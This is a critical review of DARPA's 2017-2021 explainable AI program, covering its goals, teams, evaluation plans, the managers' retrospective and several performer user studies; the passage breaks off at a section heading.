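# Retrospective assessments of DARPA's explainable AI program

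## The program and the papers that look back on it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making an AI system's decisions understandable to people. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran a program of the same name from 2017 to 2021. It paid twelve teams ("performers" in DARPA's vocabulary) from universities, companies and research institutes to develop systems that could explain their decisions and to study what makes an explanation work. As the program closed, its managers published a retrospective, and performers wrote up their lessons in a special issue of the journal *Applied AI Letters*.

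### Why DARPA wanted explanations

Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print their inference steps as a rough explanation. These programs were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. The methods that replaced them learn from data and form their own internal representations. A deep neural network, for instance, labels an image through many layers of numerical calculation, with no step that a person could read as a reason. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, described the problem as partly a result of AI's success, since the newer methods worked better but people understood them less. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), the old printouts had not satisfied users either, because a summary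 of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

DARPA began planning the program in 2015 with military users in mind. Its two standard examples were an intelligence analyst and an operator of autonomous vehicles or drones. The analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of images, video and text. Such software often raises false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which items to report. The operator sends a vehicle or drone on missions and needs to know which missions it can handle. Both are end users, meaning people who rely on an AI system's output but did not build the system. DARPA did not design the program around the different needs of engineers who want to debug a model.

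The program's stated goal was to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha define appropriate trust as knowing when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to, so an explanation fails if it makes people trust a system more when the system is wrong. DARPA wanted explanations to justify single decisions, but also to show users a system's general strengths and weaknesses, give them a sense of how it would behave in future and perhaps let them correct its mistakes.

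DARPA's planners saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. They considered deep learning the most accurate and least explainable family of methods, and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow) the most explainable and least accurate. They hoped to fund a range of methods so that future developers could choose a balance between the two. The graph DARPA used to illustrate the tension, which it labeled "notional", was based on a judgment about the methods of the day, not on measurements.

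### Three technical strategies

DARPA suggested three ways to get an explanation out of machine learning, and left bidders free to propose others.

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network, or trains a second one beside it, so that the system learns features a person can recognise or generates an explanation along with its answer.
- **Interpretable models** replace the opaque model with one whose structure people can inspect directly, such as a short list of if-then rules learned from data.
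- **Model induction** leaves the opaque model as it is, feeds it many inputs, observes the outputs and fits a simpler model that approximates its behaviour.

The strategies have different risks. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful to how the model works, though the model may be less accurate. Model induction applies to almost any system, but the simpler model is only an approximation, so a user may get a clear explanation of something the original system does not do. Deep explanation can have the same problem, because a second network that has learned to produce plausible sentences may not describe the first network's actual calculation.

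Several teams in the program explained image-based systems with saliency maps, overlays that mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. If a system labels a photograph "bicycle", the overlay might highlight the wheels. The user still has to work out why the wheels mattered and whether the system would recognize a bicycle whose wheels are out of view.

### The teams

Eleven teams built explainable systems. DARPA required each to deliver a model and an explanation interface together, because it expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with research on how people use computers. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, the program's first manager, David Gunning, therefore asked that every team include a research group from each discipline.

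The work covered two problem areas. "Data analytics" meant classifying events in images, video and text, as the analyst's software does. "Autonomy" meant explaining agents that learn a course of action by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The table summarizes how Gunning and Aha described the teams' plans early in the program.

| Lead institution | What the team set out to build | Problem area |
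|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Neural networks that explain driving decisions and answers about images, partly by modelling what the user believes | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models, learned by experimenting on a trained system and presented as narratives | Both |
| UCLA | Structured models of scenes and tasks, explained through dialogue | Both |
| Oregon State | An interface for assessing agents that play strategy games | Autonomy |
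| PARC | Shared terms in which a user and a simulated drone's control system can discuss its flights | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Methods for explaining reinforcement learning in general | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers about images and video, with the visual evidence displayed | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Answers about images, supported by text, highlighted regions, similar cases and reasons against the alternatives | Data analytics |
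| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that recognise activities in video and text | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | Training examples selected to show a user why a model decided as it did | Data analytics |

The twelfth performer, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked it to summarise existing theories, turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and test the predictions against the other teams' results.

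IHMC contributed an early diagram of what should happen when an explanation succeeds. The user receives a recommendation with an explanation, which they may or may not find satisfying. The explanation then changes the user's mental model, which is their working idea of how the system behaves and why. A more accurate mental model should help the user do the task better and better judge when to rely on the system. Each step can fail independently. A user may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or learn something true about the system that makes no difference to the task. The diagram therefore gave evaluators a reason to measure satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust separately.

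### How the program planned to test explanations

Gunning and Aha rejected the idea that software alone could score an explanation. DARPA wanted user studies, in which people work with a system while researchers measure their understanding, trust or performance. To test a participant's mental model of the AI, for example, researchers can ask the participant to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

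The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) served as the government evaluator. With IHMC's help it wrote a template for the first round of studies that called for four conditions:

- people use the explainable system with its explanations switched off;
- people use it with full explanations;
- people use it with partial explanations, so that researchers can see which features help;
- people use a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations at all.

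The first two conditions use the same underlying model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation. The last condition, a strong conventional system, is needed to detect whether a team has made its model easier to explain by making it less capable.

DARPA divided the four-year program into two phases. In Phase 1, which began in May 2017, research teams had 18 months to demonstrate their technology on test problems they chose themselves. In Phase 2, planned to last 30 months, the systems were to be compared on common problems defined by the evaluator. In 2016, Gunning advised bidders to avoid problems tailored to a single project and to consider ones that could grow into an open international competition. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), listed candidate problems that included answering questions about images, recognising activities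 in video, playing strategy games and controlling vehicles. The teams also had to deliver software at the end, which became the basis of a public toolkit.

The testing plan loosened as the program went on. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing Phase 2 as a series of evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator had selected, and the program later moved away from a common set of problems in favour of variety. That choice limits what anyone can conclude from the results, because two teams that tested different explanations on different tasks with different participants have not shown which explanation is better.

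Gunning and Aha call NRL, the program's evaluator, independent. It was independent of the performers, although it belongs to the same department as DARPA. But in Phase 1, NRL only set standards for the tests. The performers designed and ran the experiments on their own systems, using NRL's framework as a guide.

### What it cost

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.090 million for the explainable AI program in fiscal year 2017, $18.446 million for 2018 and a request of $22.000 million for 2019, or about $51.5 million in total. This total leaves out 2020 and 2021. The document dates from February 2018, so the amounts for 2018 and 2019 were plans and may differ from what DARPA spent.

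In the briefing for bidders, Gunning expected 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Eleven teams at those rates would cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year, which is roughly consistent with the three budget figures. I found no reliable total for all four years, so any single number for the program's cost deserves caution.

### The retrospective and the special issue

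*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), referred to below as the retrospective, is the managers' own account. All four authors worked on the program on the government's side. Gunning created it and managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. Eric Vorm of NRL led the evaluation team. Yunyan Wang, who also publishes as Jennifer Yunyan Wang, supported DARPA as a technical contractor. They aimed to describe what had succeeded, what had failed and what they had learned, and judged that the program had laid a foundation for later research.

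The article is described as an editorial and states that no new data were created or analysed for it. It summarises other people's studies, so a reader who wants to check a finding has to go to the performers' papers for the experimental design and the numbers.

Its preprint record shows that the journal accepted it three weeks after submission. The authors submitted it on 9 November 2021, and an editor took it on two days later. By 15 November the reviews were complete and the editor had asked for minor revisions. The revised version arrived on 29 November, and the journal accepted it the next day. The record gives neither the number of reviewers nor their names. This speed is unremarkable for an editorial and is not evidence of carelessness. But the journal's acceptance adds little to the authors' own authority, because the reviewers had no new experiment to examine and only a few days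 to question a summary of four years' work.

The retrospective's authors also had charge of the papers around it. British Library catalogue records for the special issue, volume 2, issue 4 of *Applied AI Letters*, name the same four people as guest editors. The records support a firm match between paper and team in two cases:

- **Oregon State:** Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, summarise a series of user studies on how people assess an AI agent.
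- **Rutgers:** Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, validation, and generalization for explainable artificial intelligence*, present Bayesian Teaching, the team's approach from the start of the program, as a framework that could unify research on explanation.

Both papers appeared online in September 2021, two months before the managers submitted their retrospective. They offer different kinds of evidence. Dodge and colleagues report experiments with human participants, and readers can inspect how the experiments were done. Yang and colleagues make a theoretical case for their own framework, and its worth depends on whether other researchers find it useful.

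The special issue is therefore not an outside review of the XAI program. DARPA chose and funded the performers who reported in it, and program officials edited the issue and wrote the overview. Both groups had some reason to present the work well, since a program manager's reputation rests partly on what the program achieved and researchers may want DARPA funding again. Even if every paper is accurate, the record could be skewed, because teams with disappointing results might have submitted nothing or editors might have preferred papers that fit the program's account of itself. Agreement between the retrospective and a performer's paper is also weak confirmation, because the managers drew on the performers' work.

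None of this shows that a particular paper is wrong. Guest editors do not necessarily referee the papers they handle, and the catalogue records do not show who did. The value of a controlled experiment depends on its design, including whether it has a sound comparison group, and not on who funded it or edited the paper. Insiders also know things that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as which plans the teams abandoned and why. Their reports of failure are easier to believe than their claims of success, because admitting failure goes against their own interest. Dodge and colleagues, for example, put a disappointing result in the title of their paper in the managers' own issue.

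## What the program's managers reported

In the retrospective, the managers admitted two large departures from the original plan, listed several findings and claimed a lasting influence on the field. DARPA's 2016 briefing for bidders set milestones for each part of the work, so readers can check how much of the plan was carried out.

| Planned in 2016 | Outcome in the managers' account |
|---|---|
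| Three evaluations, one in Phase 1 and two in Phase 2 | Done |
| Common test problems for all teams in Phase 2 | Dropped in favour of many different domains |
| Evaluator's tests of conventional AI methods, as a baseline | No results given |
| Summary of psychological theories of explanation | Done |
| Computational model of explanation, validated against Phase 2 results | Not achieved; descriptive models instead |
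| Software libraries and toolkits | A public toolkit |

### Two changes of plan

DARPA expected the evaluator to spend Phase 1 defining the common test problems and metrics, one set for data analytics and one for autonomy. It also expected the evaluator to test existing machine learning methods as a baseline.

The managers write that it "quickly became clear" that exploring many approaches across many domains would be more valuable. This is plausible, because a team that explains drone flights and a team that recognises cooking steps in video have little use for the same test, and a forced choice could have ended promising work early. But the managers do not say who made the decision or what convinced them. The change had probably begun by the program's midpoint, since the phase DARPA called "Comparative Evaluations" in 2016 appears as "Government Evaluations" in Gunning and Aha's 2019 schedule.

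Instead of a shared test, the evaluators used an instrument they called the explanation scoring system (ESS) to rate how well each team had designed its user studies. A study could get a high rating even if the explanation it tested did not work.

The program also failed to produce a computational model of explanation. DARPA had asked IHMC, the psychology team, for reports on existing theories after 6 and 12 months, a model after 24 months and finished software at the end of the program. The managers concede that the model proved "a bridge too far". IHMC instead delivered descriptive models, such as the diagram of the steps from explanation to appropriate trust.

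A descriptive model of explanation names the steps involved, which helps researchers decide what to measure at each one, and the managers call IHMC's models critical to the evaluations. But such a model doesn't predict whether a given explanation will help a given user with a given task, so it is hard to disprove by experiment. Gunning and Aha's schedule already called for a "theoretical" model, which suggests that the program had scaled back its goal two years before the managers acknowledged it in the retrospective.

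The managers give no reason for the failure and do not connect it with the loss of the common problems. The two may be related, because IHMC's validation depended on comparable results from many teams, and results from unrelated tasks would have made a poor test. The theories may also have been too vague to turn into software.

### The user studies

A few months earlier, in a July 2021 slide presentation to the US National Academies titled *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's user studies. Researchers had guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 had taken part alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. The retrospective repeats these totals and adds that a local ethics board and then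 a Defense Department office reviewed every study protocol.

The total number of participants reflects an impressive effort, but it is a weaker guide to the strength of the findings because it combines separate experiments with different systems and questions. A large sample in one experiment does not make the results of another more precise. About 85% of the participants worked unsupervised. This is a cheap way to get large samples, but people recruited online may differ a good deal from the analysts and drone operators DARPA had planned the program for. One team, PARC, had intended to test its system with people in those jobs. The published totals do not show how many participants across the program held them.

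Turek drew six lessons from the studies:

- Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve a user's performance only if the task is difficult enough for the help to matter.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable for unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
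- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users advise a system raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The finding about preference is the least useful of these, since people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. The lessons about difficulty and mental effort are more interesting because they conflict. An analyst who can see at a glance that the software has mislabelled a truck does not need a saliency map, while one who faces a hard case under time pressure might need help but have no attention to spare for a complicated explanation. Designers therefore have to fit the explanation to the task, because a method that helps in one setting could easily fail in another.

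The lesson about AI errors also has a practical problem, because users generally do not know in advance when the AI is wrong. They would have to read explanations of many correct decisions to catch the few wrong ones, and the effort might cancel the benefit. The lesson about changing measures is too brief to interpret with confidence. If it means that people's trust or understanding shifts as they get used to a system, a single-session study, the easiest kind to run online, could give a misleading result.

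The slide lists one source, a report dated 16 May 2019 on the Phase 1 evaluations. Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research, a contractor, wrote it with David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. Phase 1 covered only the first of the three evaluations. At least one of the lessons must come from another source, because the Berkeley study of advice and trust appeared in 2020. Turek does not indicate which of the other lessons rest on the Phase 1 results, how many studies support each lesson, or how large the effects were. The lessons are best read as a manager's summary, and the evidence for them has to come from the individual experiments.

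### Whether explanation makes a system more accurate

DARPA began the program assuming a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. By the end, the managers reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it additional supervision, which leads it to learn better representations of the world. For example, an ordinary bird classifier learns only from the name of the species in each photograph. If it also has to learn to mention the bird's yellow throat, it receives a second signal about which features matter. The managers described this as an intuition that may not hold in all cases.

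Turek's slides offer a concrete example, a technique called Guided Zoom from the team led by UC Berkeley. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Zoom*, designed it for images whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog. On such images a network often ranks the right answer near the top without putting it first. In their tests an ordinary network's first guess was right for 86.9% of the dog photographs, but the correct breed was among its top five guesses for 98.9%. Guided Zoom tries to pick the right answer out of that short list:

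1. An ordinary image classifier ranks the possible classes for a photograph.
2. For each of the top three or five classes, a saliency method finds the patch of the image that most supports that class, for instance a bird's head.
3. A second network scores how well the patch fits the class. Its training data are patches from images that the first network had classified correctly.
4. The system blacks out the patch and searches again, twice, which may turn up the tail and then a wing.
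5. The system adds up the scores, with 40% of the weight on the original prediction and 60% on the three patches, and chooses the class with the highest total.

The gains were consistent but modest.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Guided Zoom, as Turek reported it | Best Guided Zoom result with the same base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
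| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 88.9% | 89.1% |

Turek's figures match Bargal and colleagues' results for a variant that combines three saliency methods and did slightly worse than the main version. His figures mean about 11 to 15% fewer errors. The technique also helped a stronger base network, raising its accuracy on birds from 86.5% to 87.7%, so the gain does not depend on starting with a weak network.

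Guided Zoom is reasonable evidence that a method developed for explanation can make a classifier more accurate, but weak evidence for the mechanism in the retrospective, because nobody trained the original network to explain anything. That network's internal representations don't change, and the correction happens afterwards, when the system classifies a new image. The second network does get additional supervision from patches that the saliency method selected, but this has no effect on the original network. Bargal and colleagues distinguish Guided Zoom from earlier work that used saliency during training, which would test the managers' idea more directly.

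Part of the improvement could also come from added computing and detail rather than from explanation, because Turek's table compares one network with a pair of networks, and the additional network gets a close-up view of the image. The figures also do not settle the supposed conflict between accuracy and explainability. The base network is as opaque as before, and a higher accuracy score does not show that any user understood its decisions better.

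A driving model from the same Berkeley-led team fits the managers' mechanism more closely. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, used driving videos with people's descriptions of what the car did and why. Their model learns to generate a sentence about the scene ("the road is wet"), convert it into an action ("slow down") and set the car's path and speed. It therefore learns from written reasons as well as recorded human driving.

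Kim and colleagues report that the model matched or outperformed earlier ones at predicting how the drivers controlled their cars. However, the model also had an object-recognition component already trained on a separate set of street scenes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

### Letting users give advice

The managers' claim about advice comes mainly from the same driving paper. They call it "intriguing" that a system's ability to take advice improves users' trust beyond what explanations achieve, and they expect systems that can both give and receive explanations to be key to helping people and AI work together more closely. Turek made a stronger claim in his slides, writing that the program had demonstrated that advice significantly improves trust and also improves the safety of self-driving cars.

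The idea developed over several papers. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), whom Turek also cites, had taught a driving model to explain its actions in words. *Grounding Human To Vehicle Advice for Self Driving Vehicles* (Kim, 2019) then presented a controller that accepts remarks about the immediate scene, such as a warning that someone is pushing a stroller across the road. The 2020 model was supposed to learn general rules in advance, so that a passenger would not have to repeat "slow down when the road is wet" in every storm.

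Kim and colleagues' *Supplemental Material* describes how they tested trust. They recruited 20 people online who spoke English, knew US driving rules and had at least some driving experience, and divided them into two groups of ten. The participants watched the model drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. The scenarios were a red light, a red light in heavy rain, a stop marking on the road and a jaywalking pedestrian. One group saw only the car's behaviour. The other also saw a map of the model's attention and a written explanation, first without advice to the car and then with it. The participants then described why the system had failed, rated their confidence in that answer and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

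Kim and colleagues conclude that their system "can increase user trust", which is more cautious than Turek's wording. The caution is justified because each condition had only ten people, so one or two people changing their minds can noticeably shift the average rating on a five-point scale. The study is a useful first test, but it cannot give a reliable estimate of how much advice raises trust.

The order of events is a bigger problem than the sample. The same ten people rated the explained system first and the advised system second, so some of the difference could reflect growing familiarity. They were also asked why the system had failed, which implies that they had watched it make mistakes. If the car then stopped at the red light after receiving advice, its better driving gave them an obvious reason to trust it more. To separate the effect of giving advice from that of better driving,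 the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same improvement without any advice.

The advice in the simulator was also simpler than the general rules that motivated the model. The researchers supplied facts about the scene, such as "the light is red", which a car should be able to detect without a person's help. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether people would trust a car more because it had learned their rules for driving in fog.

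Even a large and certain rise in trust would not meet DARPA's original goal of appropriate trust. A passenger who has watched one successful correction might relax too much at the next crossing, where nobody gives advice. The study's trust question does not measure whether a passenger's confidence is justified. Four simulated scenarios can show that advice changes what a car does, but they are far too few to establish that it makes a car safer in traffic.

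*Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars*, by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues in the special issue, presents the same approach as the 2020 paper, and its abstract closely follows the earlier one. It belongs to the same line of work and should not count as an independent replication.

### Different users, mixed teams and unfinished measures

The managers conclude that there is currently no universal solution to XAI because different people need different explanations. They give the example of a doctor explaining a diagnosis to another doctor, to the patient or to a review board. They speculate that future systems might automatically adjust explanations to the person, but consider this well beyond the technology of 2021.

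The conclusion is sensible, but later interviews and reviews support it better than the doctor example does. The XAI program could not easily establish it, because DARPA had planned the work around end users. Turek's slides show that this focus had widened by 2021. They distinguish end users, who need help with a decision, from developers, who use explanations to modify a system, and from policymakers and regulators, who need to know whether a system's decisions are defensible.

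One example of work for this wider audience is a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for finding poisoned classifiers. An attacker can poison a classifier by tampering with its training so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the image. The tool slightly changes images until the classifier gives a wrong answer. If the classifier is poisoned, those changes may resemble the trigger. A person can then crop out or recolour the suspicious pattern, add it to other images and see whether it causes the same mistake.

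Turek reports that a person using the tool did better than the automated detection systems available in September 2020. His slide gives no detection rates or number of participants, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The Carnegie Mellon team also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. Turek recommends automated screening followed by human review. The tool is one of the more practical results he presents, because a security reviewer has a definite question and can test the answer. However, that reviewer is debugging the model, which is a different job from the analyst's or the drone operator's.

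The managers also report that the most effective teams combined computer science with fields such as human-computer interaction and experimental psychology. The program could not properly test this, because DARPA required every team that built a system to mix disciplines, so there were no single-discipline teams for comparison. The managers' impression still deserves some weight, because the depth of collaboration must have varied and they could watch it closely. But they do not say how they measured effectiveness. If they judged teams by the quality of their user studies, teams with experimental psychologists would be expected to do better.

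The managers write that the program helped develop the basic techniques for measuring an explanation's effectiveness, but that much more needs to be done and the measures still have to become well established and easy for developers to use. In 2016 DARPA had expected the evaluator to settle on metrics during the first phase. After four years of research, user studies were still the "gold standard", so a developer who wants to know whether an explanation works usually has to recruit people and run an experiment.

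### The claim to have launched a field

The managers make their broadest claims at the end of the retrospective. They say that the program "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research on explanation, inside and outside its own teams, and laid the foundation for later work. They list among its results a new portfolio of techniques and a more refined understanding of users, psychology and measurement, and they point to the public toolkit as a way to pass on the software and lessons. They also write that the AI apocalypse had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity", though none of the program's experiments addressed that question.

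The managers' own history of the field suggests that "foundation" overstates the program's role. They acknowledge that by 2015 researchers were already visualising the layers of image-recognition networks and building models out of readable rules. Others had already developed LIME, an early model-induction method. These three approaches correspond to the strategies that DARPA then funded. The program could still have been a catalyst, by bringing money and attention to work that had already started.

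To show that the program increased interest in explainable AI, its managers would need some idea of what would have happened without it. By 2019, Gunning and Aha could cite a series of workshops on explanation at major AI conferences, but interest might have grown anyway as companies and governments began to use deep learning for more important decisions. The retrospective does not compare the program with research that DARPA did not fund.

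### Goals without a score

The retrospective describes what the teams tried in more detail than what they achieved. It gives no program-wide results for the following goals, although DARPA planned from the start to measure most of them.

- **The balance between accuracy and explainability.** The managers claim a portfolio of methods but do not show how accurate each one is, how well it explains itself or what a developer gives up by choosing it. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a synopsis on the website of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still described the portfolio as something the program aimed to create, a year after the research had ended. That may simply be old text that nobody updated.
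- **Appropriate trust.** A score would show how often users accepted the AI's correct recommendations and rejected its wrong ones, with and without explanations. The managers report that advice raised trust, which is a different result.
- **Mental models.** Turek gives one encouraging example, in which radiologists predicted the output of a system that detects collapsed lungs better than they predicted the condition itself. One example does not show how explanations affected prediction across the program.
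- **Task performance.** Turek's lessons explain when an explanation might help or get in the way. Neither he nor the retrospective gives the share of studies in which users made better decisions, or the average improvement.
- **Correction of errors.** In 2016 DARPA listed this as "extra credit", covering both whether users could identify a system's mistakes and whether they could fix them. The driving studies and the Carnegie Mellon tool both bear on it, but the managers do not say how many teams attempted it or how many succeeded.

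The scores are missing partly because the program dropped the common problems. An average across drone flights, cooking videos and medical images would have meant little, so the managers were right not to report one. They could still have published a table listing each study's comparison group, number of participants and result, including results that showed no benefit. Without that table, readers of the retrospective cannot tell whether explanations helped people in most of the program's experiments or only in a few.

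## Controlled user studies by the program's teams

The teams' papers give details that the managers left out, such as who took part in an experiment, what each group saw and how the researchers measured understanding. The experiments below come from Oregon State, Rutgers and SRI International. Most compare people who saw different explanations, or none, and test how well they could describe an AI system, predict its decisions or find its mistakes.

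### Reward bars and saliency maps

Oregon State's series began with an experiment on 124 people, which *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes in full. The participants watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and each turn it must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. The team built its own game because commercial strategy games offer so many possible moves that viewers notice different decisions, and the team needed everyone to judge the same ones.

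The agent had learned to estimate the future score it could expect from each possible attack. A single number shows which attack the agent prefers but not why. The researchers therefore trained the agent to make six separate estimates, for damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The total is their sum:

> expected score of an attack = sum of the expected scores from the six types of reward

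Reward bars display the six estimates side by side. A person can compare the bars for two attacks and see, for example, that the agent chose one because it predicted less damage to a friendly fort. The bars show the actual numbers the agent adds up to make its choice, not an approximation. The saliency maps show which parts of the game affected each estimate. The researchers made them by varying one property at a time, such as an object's health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measuring how much the estimate changed.

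One group of participants saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. The team recruited them at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move and then saw the move with any explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions on four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

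Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. If the explanations had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 200 experiments (p = 0.005). The two types of explanation also seemed to draw attention to different things. All eight people who noticed that the agent was "paranoid" about hurting its allies had seen reward bars. This was a real flaw, which arose because the agent had sometimes attacked at random during training and had learned to predict penalties for hitting allies, even though it would no longer incur them. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence is weaker, since only 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

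Prediction accuracy varied widely between decisions in every group. On some decisions, all four groups scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. On four others, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined, and some complained that the display was confusing.

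Accuracy did not improve over the session either. Participants predicted each move before they saw the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help them predict later moves. Fourteen decisions may have been too few to learn much from. The written test may also have been too lenient toward people who had seen explanations. Someone who has spent two hours looking at bars of expected rewards is likely to write that the agent adds up expected rewards, whether or not they can use that fact to predict its next move.

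### An agent that plans ahead

In the special issue, Dodge and colleagues speculate that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of its own. It was "model-free", meaning it scored each action without predicting what would happen next. The team therefore built a "model-based" agent for a two-player game in StarCraft 2. It predicts the state of the game after each possible move and the opponent's reply, then searches the resulting tree of futures for the best option. The tree can serve as the explanation, though in full it is far too large for a person to read.

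The researchers compared the two kinds of agent in a study of 22 university students, 11 in each group. All had some experience of strategy games, and none had expertise in AI. The interface was the same for both groups, but the model-free agent had no predicted futures to display, so its tree was only one level deep. The researchers counted "explanation-informed" statements, which had to draw on the explanation and concern the AI's reasoning. Guesses about the AI and remarks on how it ought to play did not count.

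The model-based group made 48 such statements and the model-free group made 20. The model-based group made more simple observations (23 against 7), inferences (16 against 9) and reports of flaws or confusing explanations (9 against 4). Ten of the 11 people in the model-based group made at least one such statement, compared with five of 11 in the model-free group.

Dodge and colleagues call this encouraging, which seems about right. In groups of 11, a few talkative people can produce much of the total, so the number of people who made any such statement is a safer measure than the number of statements. For that measure, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The model-based group also had more explanation to talk about. The count doesn't show whether the statements were correct, so it measures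 how much people used the explanation, not how well they understood the agent.

### After-Action Review for AI

The team's next idea was that people needed a procedure for working through explanations. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted one from the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. Their version, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), involves a facilitator and one or more assessors and has seven steps:

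1. The facilitator defines the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. An assessor identifies what actually happened.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor records what they learned from the decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

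Steps 3 to 6 repeat for every decision. In the earliest test, which was informal, eleven people worked one at a time and wrote their answers on index cards while they looked at explanations that the researchers had drawn beforehand. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues report in a fuller account of the early work that participants found the process helped them organise their thoughts. But everyone in such a study uses the process, so the study cannot show that people do better with it than without it.

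Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, compared people who used the AAR/AI process with people who did not. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI class, and a coin flip decided who would use the process. Because of COVID-19, the participants took part from home by video call. They all watched the same game, saw the same search trees and looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning at the same two points.

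The researchers knew of ten flaws, five at each point. In one, the agent predicted that a base would regain health, which the rules do not allow. In another, it predicted that the opponent would have two units of a type, when the opponent had only one building for that type and it could produce only one unit per round. These errors arose naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some that people in pilot tests rarely found.

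Recall and precision summarise the results. Recall is the share of the ten known flaws that a participant found, with partial credit for an incomplete description. Precision is the share of a participant's reports that identified one of those flaws.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
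| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The improvement in recall is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The improvement in precision is less certain (p = 0.046), but it matters because people who report more problems usually get a higher share of them wrong. People using the process did at least as well on all ten flaws the researchers examined, one of which nobody found without it. Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find any given flaw. That figure is an average odds ratio, which can make a difference look larger than a ratio of probabilities does. Average recall was about three times as high with the process as without it.

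Both groups still missed most of the flaws. Even with the process, a typical participant earned the equivalent of credit for about two of the ten flaws, and most reports did not match a known flaw. Khanna and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the two-hour session. They had also declined to define a flaw, telling participants "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", so some of the unmatched reports may have been reasonable complaints about strategy. Still, a list of mostly false alarms would be of limited use to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

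It is also hard to tell which part of the process helped. People using it answered extra questions about why the agent had acted and what they would change, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the search tree before starting another. They also spent significantly more time on the task. The extra time may be how a structured review helps, since people who have to answer questions slow down and look harder. But a group that spent the same time without the questions would have shown whether the structure matters apart from the added time.

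In the experiment, people used the same explanation better when they had a procedure to follow. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment could not test whether explanations help people find flaws. The researchers also cut the search tree down to a part that contained every flaw and told participants that the agent would lose. This made the task easier than it would be for an operator with a full search tree and no warning.

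### Choosing examples that teach

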